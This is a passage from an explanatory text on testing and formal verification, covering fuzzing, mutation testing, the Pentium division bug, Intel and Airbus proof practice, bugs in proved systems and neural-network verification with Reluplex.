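Holmes later co-wrote a criticism of the method itself, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath et al., 2020). The paper points out that developers write tests to exercise behaviour, not to reach a set number such as 100. The number of tests, the coverage and the faults found all rise together as a result, so holding one fixed and correlating the others doesn't show which one is responsible.

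Studies that ask whether a suite finds one particular bug also have a statistical problem. For example, 23 of the Closure compiler's 6,068 tests detect one bug. About 91% of suites made from a random tenth of the tests include at least one of those 23, so they find the bug whatever else they contain. Even a perfect measure of suite quality would then have a correlation of only about 0.56 with finding it. This is less of a problem for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many faults detected.

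Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to what a developer might do. For each of 231 real bugs in Java programs, they picked developer-written tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage, and compared these with the same number picked at random. The tests chosen for coverage were more likely to find the bug, so coverage is useful for choosing among tests that people wrote for some purpose. This is compatible with the flight guidance results, where coverage was the tool's only target.

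### Mutation testing

The artificial faults in these studies are mutants, copies of a program with one small change. A test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The target in mutation testing is to find or write tests that kill every mutant, except those that behave exactly like the original. In the limiter, no test can kill the mutant that changes "speed > cap" to "speed >= cap", because the change only matters when the two are equal, and then the program returns the same value either way.

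A more useful mutant deletes the line "cap = MAX". The two tests that covered every branch still return 100 and 120. To kill this mutant, a tester needs an input on which the two programs differ, which means mode 998 and a speed above 120. On the input (121, 998), the mutant correctly returns 120 but the original returns 121, so the tester discovers a bug in the original.

Branch coverage required only that a test execute the line, but mutation testing also requires the line to have a visible effect in that test, so it accounts for masking automatically.

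Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* and found that killing mutants predicts finding real bugs more strongly than statement coverage does, even after accounting for coverage. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the best strategy was to select tests by coverage until no remaining test added any, and then by mutants. They note that Google's use of mutation testing follows a similar order.

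Mutation testing takes a lot of computation because the tests have to run on thousands of altered programs. Like any method based on a fault model, it can also miss faults that the model doesn't include. In the Bombardier experiments, tests generated to kill mutants detected more faults than tests generated for branch coverage, but they were no better than the engineers' tests, partly because some of the planted faults didn't resemble any change on the tool's list.

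### Random characters and random properties

Random tests had done surprisingly well in these comparisons despite their simplicity. Their modern history began in 1988, when Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line kept inserting stray characters into his commands, and he was most surprised by how many standard programs crashed as a result.

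Miller and his students wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of random characters, which they fed to nearly 90 utilities on seven versions of the Unix operating system. In their 1990 study, between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung on each version. Mistakes with pointers and arrays were among the main causes. When Miller's group repeated the experiment in 2020 with the same method, 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 12 of 76 on macOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD still crashed or hung.

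Fuzz could recognise only crashes and hangs. QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000 for the programming language Haskell, combined random inputs with a much better oracle. The programmer writes a property that should hold for every input, and the tool searches for a counterexample, by default with 100 random cases. The limiter's property is one line, limit(speed, mode) ≤ 120. For a sorting program, the property might be that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Other common properties are that a fast program gives the same results as a slow but simple one, or that decoding an encoded message returns the original. The decoding check can miss matching errors in the two steps, such as those Google's faulty processor core made in encryption and decryption.

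Some properties apply only to inputs that random generation rarely produces. A property about inserting a number into a sorted list, for example, needs a sorted list to start with, but a random list of ten different numbers is sorted only about once in 3.6 million tries. Discarding the unsorted lists leaves mostly very short ones, so QuickCheck lets programmers write their own generators, such as one that builds sorted lists directly. Later versions also shrink a failing input by trying simpler variants. If the limiter failed on speed 1,903,442,017 and mode 998, shrinking could reduce the speed to 121, which makes the cause much easier to see.

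Programmers have since ported QuickCheck to most major languages, and language models now write some of the properties it tests. Rushby describes a related use in theorem provers. Many conjectures are false, so a researcher can have the computer search randomly for a counterexample before spending hours on a proof.

### The AFL loop

Purely random bytes rarely get far into a program that expects, say, an image file. The program rejects them at the first check. American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, improves on this by using coverage as feedback:

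1. **Instrument.** When AFL compiles the program, it adds a few instructions at each branch point, which record every jump from one block of code to another.
2. **Pick an input.** AFL keeps a queue of inputs, starting with a few examples from the tester.
3. **Change it.** It flips bits, adds or subtracts small numbers, inserts special values such as −1 or the largest integer, copies or deletes chunks, and splices two inputs together.
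4. **Run the program.** AFL notes which jumps occurred and roughly how often: once, twice, three times, four to seven times, and so on.
5. **Keep or discard.** If the run made a new jump, or made an old one a noticeably different number of times, the input joins the queue. AFL saves inputs that cause crashes or hangs separately and discards the rest.
6. **Repeat.** A fast program can go round this loop thousands of times a second.

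Suppose a file must begin with the four letters FUZZ, and the program checks them one at a time. Random bytes match all four once in 2³² tries, or about 4.3 billion. AFL saves an input that starts with F because it gets one step further, then searches from that input for the next letter. Each letter takes about 256 guesses at the right position, so all four take around a thousand. In 2014 Zalewski ran AFL on a program that reads JPEG images, starting from a text file that contained only the word "hello". AFL produced its first valid image after about six hours.

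Coverage works well here because AFL uses each input that reaches a new branch as a starting point for thousands of further variations, so it exercises the code behind that branch under many different circumstances. The flight guidance study lacked this step.

The loop still needs an oracle. Many memory errors don't crash a program immediately, so testers compile it with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as an error occurs. AddressSanitizer, which Google engineers published in 2012, surrounds each piece of memory with forbidden zones and checks every access against them, roughly doubling the running time. It would have caught Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory without crashing it. Other sanitizers detect the use of uninitialised memory and operations that the C language leaves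 undefined.

A memory sanitizer would not report an error if a limiter with a maximum of 120 returned 200. To find that fault, the tester has to add a check that crashes the program when the result exceeds 120. The check goes in the harness, the small program that feeds generated inputs to the code under test.

### Finding mode 998

Even with that check in place, blind random testing triggers the fault only about once in 8.6 billion tries, because the fault requires one exact mode out of 2³² and a speed above 120. At 10,000 tests a second, the expected wait is ten days. That is acceptable for a program this small, but if the fault also depended on one exact value of a third 32-bit input, the wait would exceed 100 million years.

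Coverage feedback hardly helps. When AFL happens to try mode 998, it sees a new branch and keeps the input, and a speed above 120 soon follows. But nothing tells it that mode 997 was closer than mode 5. The processor compares all 32 bits at once, and the answer is either yes or no. (AFL might get lucky in this case. Its list of special values includes 1,000, and it likes to add and subtract small numbers.)

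Later fuzzers get more information from the comparison itself. One approach splits it into four one-byte comparisons, so the search can proceed a byte at a time, as it did with FUZZ. If the mode starts at 0, its upper two bytes are already right. Finding the other two, with the lowest byte first, takes about 2 × 256 = 512 guesses at the right positions.

Another approach is to record both sides of the comparison. If the program had checked whether the mode equals 998, the fuzzer could copy 998 into the next input. Redqueen, from 2019, works roughly like this. The limiter instead compares 3·mode + 7 with 3001, so copying 3001 into the mode doesn't work. But the fuzzer can also try to reduce the gap between the two sides. The left side is 7 with mode 0 and 10 with mode 1. If it keeps rising by 3, it will reach 3001 at mode 998, so two runs are enough to predict the answer. Angora, from 2018,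 uses this kind of slope to guide its search.

The slope does not help with a condition such as a cryptographic checksum, where a small change to the input changes the result completely. Testers often disable such checks while fuzzing. For other hard-to-reach branches, some tools run a fuzzer until it stops reaching new ones, then use a concolic tester to solve for an input that reaches the next branch. This way, the slow solver runs only for the few branches that need it.

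### OSS-Fuzz and the price of the next bug

Heartbleed also exposed how little testing went into free software that much of the internet relied on. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes open-source projects continuously on Google's machines. The project's developers supply the harnesses, and OSS-Fuzz privately sends them each failure it finds, along with the input that caused it. By May 2025, Google counted more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs that the service had helped find and fix across 1,000 projects.

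These totals are strong evidence that fuzzing finds bugs that other methods miss, since many of the projects were mature and widely used. They are weaker evidence of how many bugs remain. In 2023 Google reported that its fuzzers reached, on average, around 30% of a project's code. Reaching the rest often requires a harness that nobody has written.

Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional new bug within the same period requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

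For example, if one run in a thousand triggers the first bug, one in two thousand the second, one in four thousand the third, and so on, each bug takes about twice as many runs to find as the one before. Finding twenty more bugs then takes about a million times as many runs. Improving the fuzzer can raise those probabilities, as comparison feedback does for the limiter, whereas extra hardware only allows more runs in the same time.

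### When the fuzzer finds nothing

A fuzzer may run for weeks without a failure, and someone then has to decide whether to stop it. If every input were drawn independently from the same random source, the 3/n rule from statistical testing would apply, and 10 million runs without a failure would put the chance of failure per run below about 3 in 10 million.

That rule ignores everything the fuzzer has learned about the program along the way. Böhme proposed in 2018 to borrow from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If a survey keeps turning up butterflies that nobody has seen before, or has seen only once, there are probably more to come. A formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing makes this precise. Let n be the number of runs and f₁ the number of branches that exactly one run has reached. The chance that the next run reaches a new branch is then about

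f₁ / n.

If exactly 40 branches have been visited only once in 10 million runs, the estimated chance that the next run reaches something new is 4 in a million. If triggering a bug counts as reaching something new, the chance that the next run finds a bug can't be higher than the true chance that it reaches something new.

Guided fuzzers violate an assumption behind both calculations, that inputs come from a fixed source. Each new input in the queue changes what the fuzzer will try next, so a bug that was nearly unreachable may later be only a few bit flips away. Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz showed in 2021 that the standard estimates therefore substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop the fuzzer orders of magnitude too early. The researchers proposed corrected estimates that account for the changing odds.

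The estimate covers only inputs that reach something new, and a failing input may not. The limiter's passing input (100, 998) and its failing input (121, 998) follow the same branches. If the harness checks the result, the failed check is a new branch and the estimate includes it. Without that check, the fuzzer can cover every branch and the estimated chance of a discovery can fall to almost zero, while the limiter still wrongly returns 121 for the second input.

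Even a good estimate describes only the inputs that this fuzzer would generate next, so it doesn't account for an attacker who has read the source code and selects mode 998 directly.

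## Proof in place of testing, and tests of proved systems, from 1994

In October 1994, mathematics professor Thomas Nicely noticed that his computer sometimes divided incorrectly. Three machines with Intel's new Pentium processor gave a wrong answer for 1/824,633,702,441, but older computers got it right. The error was in the design, so every Pentium had it. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts that Intel had found the problem itself in May, considered it trivial and quietly corrected later chips.

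At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. In December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement, which cost it $475 million. An Intel talk, *Chips with Confidence* (2016), cites a 2003 analysis that put the cost of a similar mistake at $12 billion, because Intel was selling many more chips by then.

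### Five wrong cells in a table

The Pentium does long division in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. Let d be the divisor and p the amount still to be divided. Each step chooses a digit q and computes

next p = 4(p − qd).

The remaining digits can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so p must never exceed (8/3)d. If p is 2.6d, choosing q = 2 makes the next p 2.4d, which is within the limit, but choosing q = 0 makes it 10.4d, which is too large for later digits to correct.

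The chip finds q in a table of 2,048 cells, using the leading bits of p and d. Five cells near the upper limit contained 0 instead of 2. Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries while copying the table into the chip's design, and *Core Technologies* (1995) adds that nobody checked the copy. But *Intel's $475 million error* reports that a microscope examination of the chip found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. All 16 lie along a misplaced boundary, so a mathematical mistake is the more likely cause.

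Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, proved that a division can reach a faulty cell only from the cell directly below it. Few divisions reach one, and only about one random division in nine billion goes wrong. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, whose analysis was already circulating in the 1990s, calculated that a finished Pentium would make one such error in about 75 minutes of continuous random division.

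Tests written to exercise each part of the table would probably have missed the fault too. Pratt points out that engineers who believe no division can reach a cell won't try to construct a test for it. He also warns that hand-checked proofs give engineers false confidence and make a machine-checked proof seem unnecessary.

Intel estimated that a typical user would see an error once in 27,000 years, and IBM estimated once every few days. The error rate depends heavily on which numbers people divide. When Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided them by one another, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million.

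Intel repaired the table by putting 2 in every unused cell next to the faulty region, which removed the need to know which cells were reachable. The change also made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

### Constrained random simulation

Engineers describe a processor in a language that resembles a programming language, and simulate that description before the chip is made. Most of their tests use random inputs that satisfy constraints the engineers write. For a multiplier, the constraints might allow only valid numbers and request values close to a rounding boundary half the time. A generator picks the inputs, the simulated design processes them, and a separate reference model supplies the expected results. Engineers also list situations they want to test, measure how many have occurred, and adjust the constraints to reach the rest.

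Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* describes this work for a chip that Intel launched in 2000. The tests reached almost 90% of 2.5 million listed situations within individual units, and 75% of 250,000 that involved several units. Measuring coverage also showed that a suite of over 12,000 tests had exercised less than 10% of the paths through the processor's built-in microcode, partly because the test writers had avoided slow events such as memory faults. Adding those events to the tests revealed several bugs.

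Simulation is very slow. Intel's computers simulated the whole chip at three to five clock cycles a second. Several thousand machines together completed 238 billion cycles, including faster simulations of parts of the chip. A real 1 GHz processor runs that many cycles in four minutes. If Intel had used all 238 billion cycles for random divisions, at the original Pentium's 34 cycles each, it would have tested about seven billion divisions, while the division bug appears once in nine billion.

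The Pentium 4 was also the first Intel processor for which proof was a large part of the project from the start. Engineers concentrated on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding, where earlier bugs had escaped. Proof found just over 100 of the 7,855 bugs recorded before manufacturing, but Bentley believed that about 20 of those would not have been found by any other method in use at that stage. One of these affected multiplication for roughly 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ random pairs of inputs. He thought either this bug or a similar one affecting addition could have led to another recall.

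### Symbolic simulation

Intel's main proof method for arithmetic is symbolic simulation, which does for circuits what symbolic execution does for programs. This circuit, for example, should output a when s is 1 and b when s is 0:

```
m   = s AND a
n   = (NOT s) AND b
out = m OR n
```

An ordinary simulation with s = 1, a = 0 and b = 1 checks one of eight input combinations. If the engineer sets s to 1 but leaves a and b as symbols, s AND a becomes a, (NOT s) AND b becomes 0, and the output is a. That run covers four combinations. If s is also a symbol, the output is the formula (s AND a) OR ((NOT s) AND b), which covers all eight. A program then checks whether this formula is equivalent to the specification.

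Intel's tools store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a network of yes-or-no choices. If the variables always appear in the same order, equivalent formulas produce identical diagrams, so the formulas are easy to compare. But the diagrams can become enormous, particularly for multiplication, and engineers then have to split the proof into smaller parts.

A third kind of value, X, means "unknown" and keeps the formulas small. With s = 1 and b = X, n is 0, because 0 AND anything is 0, and the output is a, so the simulator can establish that b doesn't matter without tracking it. But X discards information. If s is X and both a and b are 1, the real output is always 1, but the simulator calculates X OR X, which is X. This can cause a false alarm but never a false proof. Engineers can therefore mark most of a large processor as X and use symbols only for the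 parts that affect the result.

### Dropping tests for the Core i7

By the time Intel designed the Core i7, it had enough experience with proof to try using it as the main method of checking a large part of a processor. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009), Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report on the execution cluster, which carries out all the chip's calculations. The cluster implements over 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor divides each instruction. A single microinstruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible input pairs.

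Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any time, for a total of about twenty person-years. They kept simulation for early checks and did a moderate amount of stress testing, but dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely. Kaivola and colleagues explain that replacing only part of this testing would have saved little. Testers aim at the situations they have listed and hope to hit unlisted ones too, so even if a proof covers half the list, they still have to run the tests for that half.

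The proofs relied on assumptions about the signals that the rest of the chip would send. The team automatically turned each assumption into a check and ran it during simulations of the whole processor. Many of the assumptions needed correction.

Three bugs reached manufactured chips:

- A store operation signalled an event incorrectly when it received negative infinity. The specification had marked that signal as "don't care", so the proof allowed any value.
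- When two threads sent out a setting at the same moment, one value replaced the other. The team hadn't yet verified that part of the design.
- The cluster reported the wrong type of memory fault. It followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster correctly, but the protocol itself was wrong.

Simulations of the whole chip caught two more bugs before manufacturing. In one case, the design and the specification matched because both had carried over outdated behaviour from an earlier project. The other bug was in logic that the team hadn't finished verifying. Altogether, wrong specifications accounted for three of the five bugs and unfinished work for two.

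Fewer bugs reached manufactured chips from this cluster than from any other. Clusters differ in difficulty, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is good evidence that proof can replace most testing of a component like this one. The team was about as large as a normal testing team, or slightly larger. It started with code and experience from a decade of earlier proofs, which a company trying this for the first time would lack.

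### Proof in aircraft certification

Aircraft makers need a regulator's agreement before they can drop a test. DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, has set out since 2011 how proof can replace some of them. Coverage measures such as MC/DC don't apply to a proof, which executes no code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, list four activities that take their place:

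1. Prove each requirement for all inputs, and justify every assumption behind the proof.
2. Check that the requirements are complete, with a specified output for every input condition.
3. Check that each output depends only on the inputs it is supposed to depend on.
4. Review the code for parts that no requirement calls for.

The speed limiter shows why the list includes more than proof. Suppose its only requirement is that the program returns the requested speed when that speed is at most 120. The program does this in every mode, so the proof succeeds. The second activity reveals that the requirement doesn't cover requests above 120. The third reveals that the result depends on the mode, which the requirement doesn't include.

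Airbus used what it calls unit proof on parts of the critical software for the A380, A400M and A350. An engineer writes a precise contract for each C function, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it. The proof replaces the function's unit tests. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after a change.

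Because the proofs are about C code, Airbus also analyses the machine code to confirm that the proved properties still hold. It still tests how the functions work together, how long they take and how they interact with the hardware. In 2010, while drafting the supplement, Brown, Delseny and colleagues wrote in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that testing the finished program "will always remain mandatory". Proof can replace tests of particular properties, such as the longest time a program can take or the most memory its function calls can use.

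Dassault-Aviation applied proof to abnormal inputs in the flight-control software of its business jets. Its engineers had to show that a few hundred internal conditions, mostly limits on the range of a number, always held. About 85% of the proofs used abstract interpretation, which calculates with sets of possible values. For instance, if x lies between 0 and 10, then 2x lies between 0 and 20. The analysis took about a person-month to set up and then saved roughly a person-month of manual reasoning on each software release. Because the saving is relative to manual reasoning, it doesn't show whether proof takes less work than testing.

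### Random programs against a proved compiler

Proofs about source code usually assume that the compiler is correct. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, reduces the risk of relying on that assumption with a machine-checked proof that its compiled code does only what the source program allows. This proof has assumptions of its own, called its trusted base. When Csmith's developers tested CompCert, these included the correctness of the part of the compiler that first reads and simplifies the C text.

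Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues described Csmith, which generates random C programs, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. C leaves some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and a program that uses one can give different outputs under two correct compilers. Csmith avoids these operations, so if the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

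Over three years, the team reported more than 325 unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including GCC and LLVM, silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. In CompCert, the wrong-code errors came from the unproved front end. Another fault arose because CompCert's model of the processor's instructions omitted a limit on the size of a number, but the assembler rejected the invalid instruction. In six years of processor time, the tests found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's proved optimisation passes, although the same random programs exposed many in the other compilers' passes. This difference is unusually strong evidence that the proof made CompCert more reliable.

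### Bugs around proved systems

Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a similar proof for the operating-system kernel seL4 in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what a mathematical specification allows. The project took about twenty person-years. Proving the C code exposed 144 bugs, in addition to 16 found by testing and other checks. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written machine instructions and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code matches the C code.

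Distributed systems, which run on several computers connected by a network, have more assumptions that can fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three proved systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results.

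Eleven bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, this layer could lose data if the server crashed while saving a new copy of its state. Three bugs were in specifications and two in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could make a program pass verification when the prover had crashed.

The researchers found no mistakes in the proved protocols that coordinate the computers, although such mistakes are common in unproved systems. They then built a tool to test the boundary between proved and unproved code. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically, so testers can gain a lot by focusing on what a proof assumes.

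### A zip file that overflows the Lean runtime

A more recent example is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but the library has other theorems about the compression format.

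*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports an attempt to find bugs in a program proved correct in Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code wouldn't know it had been proved correct. The agent then ran fuzzers with memory checkers. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code nearly 106 million times.

They found a serious bug in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then tries to read up to n bytes into a 23-byte space and may overwrite the memory beyond it. A 156-byte zip file can trigger this if its recorded content size is that large. The same kind of integer overflow broke the binary search proof, but here it was in Lean's trusted base.

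The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip by making it request more memory than the computer had. The fault was in the code that reads the structure of a zip archive, and nobody had proved anything about that code.

They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The theorems may not be the reason, because Lean is designed to prevent such errors even in programs without proofs. The memory checkers would also have missed wrong results that involved no memory error, as they would in the speed limiter.

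### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that can steal secrets even if every instruction gives the right result. Both exploit the way processors save time by starting work before they know whether they should do it. Meltdown works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker's program tries to read a secret byte that belongs to the operating system.
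2. The processor will refuse, but some models fetch the byte and briefly continue with it before the refusal takes effect.
3. The next instruction uses the byte to choose one of 256 locations in memory. The processor copies that location into its cache, a small, fast memory.
4. The processor cancels both instructions, but the copy stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 locations. The fastest one reveals the byte.

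Spectre instead tricks another program into running its own instructions too early, in a way that leaves similar traces.

A processor's specification traditionally describes the contents of memory and registers, but not the contents of the cache or how long each instruction takes. A chip could satisfy such a specification and still leak passwords. The proofs of seL4 didn't cover timing either, and its developers had to add a workaround for Meltdown.

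Secrecy also isn't a safety property as Alpern and Schneider defined the term. A single run can't show that an output depends on a secret, because the same output might have appeared whatever the secret was. A tester needs at least two runs whose inputs differ only in the secret.

Symbolic simulation can cover all such pairs at once, because each symbol's name records where a value came from. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, used this to look for leaks in the execution cluster of a later Intel Core processor. The cluster has no information about which data is secret, so they treated everything except an operation's own inputs as secret. They required the formula for the operation's result to contain only the names of those inputs and no X.

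For example, suppose a 16-bit operation leaves its data in an internal register. An 8-bit operation follows, and to save power the chip doesn't update the upper half of the register. If the specification doesn't define the upper half of the 8-bit result, the circuit may output the old data there. Checking against the specification wouldn't reveal this, since any value is acceptable. In the symbolic simulation, names from the earlier operation appear in the result, which reveals the leak.

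Of roughly 2,000 operations that Bar Kama and Kaivola examined, 10.6% had results that the specification left at least partly open, and 2.2% failed the leak check. They traced these failures to several previously unknown ways that data could leak, and confirmed the leaks in ordinary simulation. Finding the first leak took less than a month and the whole study took about two months, because the team could reuse its existing proofs. Intel dealt with the leaks before the processor went on sale.

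The simplest repair is to specify the unused part of the result, for instance as all zeros, so the usual proof covers it. Another is to restrict how the processor's microcode uses the operation, but a later change to the microcode could make the leak exploitable again. The check covered only data leaving the execution cluster through its main result connections. It did not examine caches or timing, so it would not have found Spectre or Meltdown.

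## Proving properties of neural networks, from 2017

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Developers usually test the trained network on examples they held back. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed how much such a test can miss. They searched for tiny pixel changes that would make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. People could barely see the changes, and networks trained on different examples also misclassified many of the altered images.

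These adversarial examples lie very close to inputs that the network handles correctly, and there are far too many neighbours to test. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If each number can stay the same or change by 1 in either direction, the picture has up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, variants. A search that finds no adversarial example may have missed one, and even a test suite that activates every neuron runs only a tiny fraction of the variants. To rule out adversarial examples, researchers needed proofs that cover a whole region of inputs.

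### From a network to a formula

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A trained network translates into constraints much as a program does. Its weighted sums become linear equations. Each ReLU behaves like an "if" statement, because p = ReLU(a) means that either a ≥ 0 and p = a, or a < 0 and p = 0.

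Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of a safety property for a network f:

if x is in the region D_in, then f(x) is in the safe set D_out.

For an image classifier, the region might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount ε, and the safe set might contain every output in which the photograph's label has the highest score. A network with this property is locally robust at that photograph.

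This network has only two neurons and computes the distance between its inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that y should never exceed 1. As with the speed limiter, a verifier looks for a violation:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = p + q
- y > 1

The quickest approach is to calculate with intervals, as Dassault-Aviation did for its flight-control software. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so p and q lie between 0 and 1 and y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because the calculation treats p and q as independent when they depend on the same inputs and can't both be 1.

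Linear relaxation keeps track of that dependence. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel out, which proves the property. Splitting into cases also works. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then q is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the same argument applies with the inputs swapped.

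Now suppose the limit is 0.9. The relaxation still gives an upper bound of 1, which neither proves the property nor shows that any input violates it. With the case split, the solver looks for an input with x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ − x₂ > 0.9. It can return (1, 0), which is a failing test because the network outputs 1 on it.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

A solver that tries both cases for every ReLU in a network with 300 ReLUs may face 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Before 2017, tools that considered all of a network's behaviour could handle only about 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided trying both cases for most ReLUs by adapting the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints.

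Reluplex stores the value entering each ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables, and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, which may create new ones elsewhere. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also keeps tightening the range of each variable. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, these ranges often determined the case for all the others.

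Katz and colleagues also argued that no method is likely to be fast on every network. Their argument turns logical formulas into networks. For the clause "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)),

which is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 otherwise. Adding the results for n clauses gives n exactly when the whole formula is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore be a fast SAT solver. The argument needs inputs of exactly 0 or 1, or very close to them, and the extra neurons that the paper adds to enforce this don't work as printed, because an input of 0.5 satisfies their condition too. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired the proof in 2021 and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete.

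The Reluplex team tested the tool on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a 2-gigabyte table, which developers replaced with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but a network could still give wrong advice for inputs between the simulated ones.

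The table gives seven of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

| Situation and requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each | 8 and 3 hours |
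| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, so the requirement was too strict. The violation in the last row was a real error. The network disagreed with the lookup table on that input, and the team planned to fix this by retraining.

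General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simpler queries, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three.

The ACAS Xu queries later became a standard benchmark and are now easy to settle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Reluplex had spent 110 hours on the property in the first row without a complete result. The winning tool typically took about eight seconds per network on it, including six seconds to start up. That tool used a graphics processor, but much of the improvement came from better methods, since another tool, nnenum, needed one or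 two seconds for most networks on ordinary processors.

### Bounds and branches

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds first and splits into cases only where the bounds are too loose. It extends the linear relaxation above to networks with many layers. It places one straight line above each neuron's graph and one below, and combines these lines, layer by layer, into a bound on the output in terms of the inputs.

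The lines matter a great deal. Suppose the small network has another layer, which computes

w = y − 2·ReLU(y − 0.5).

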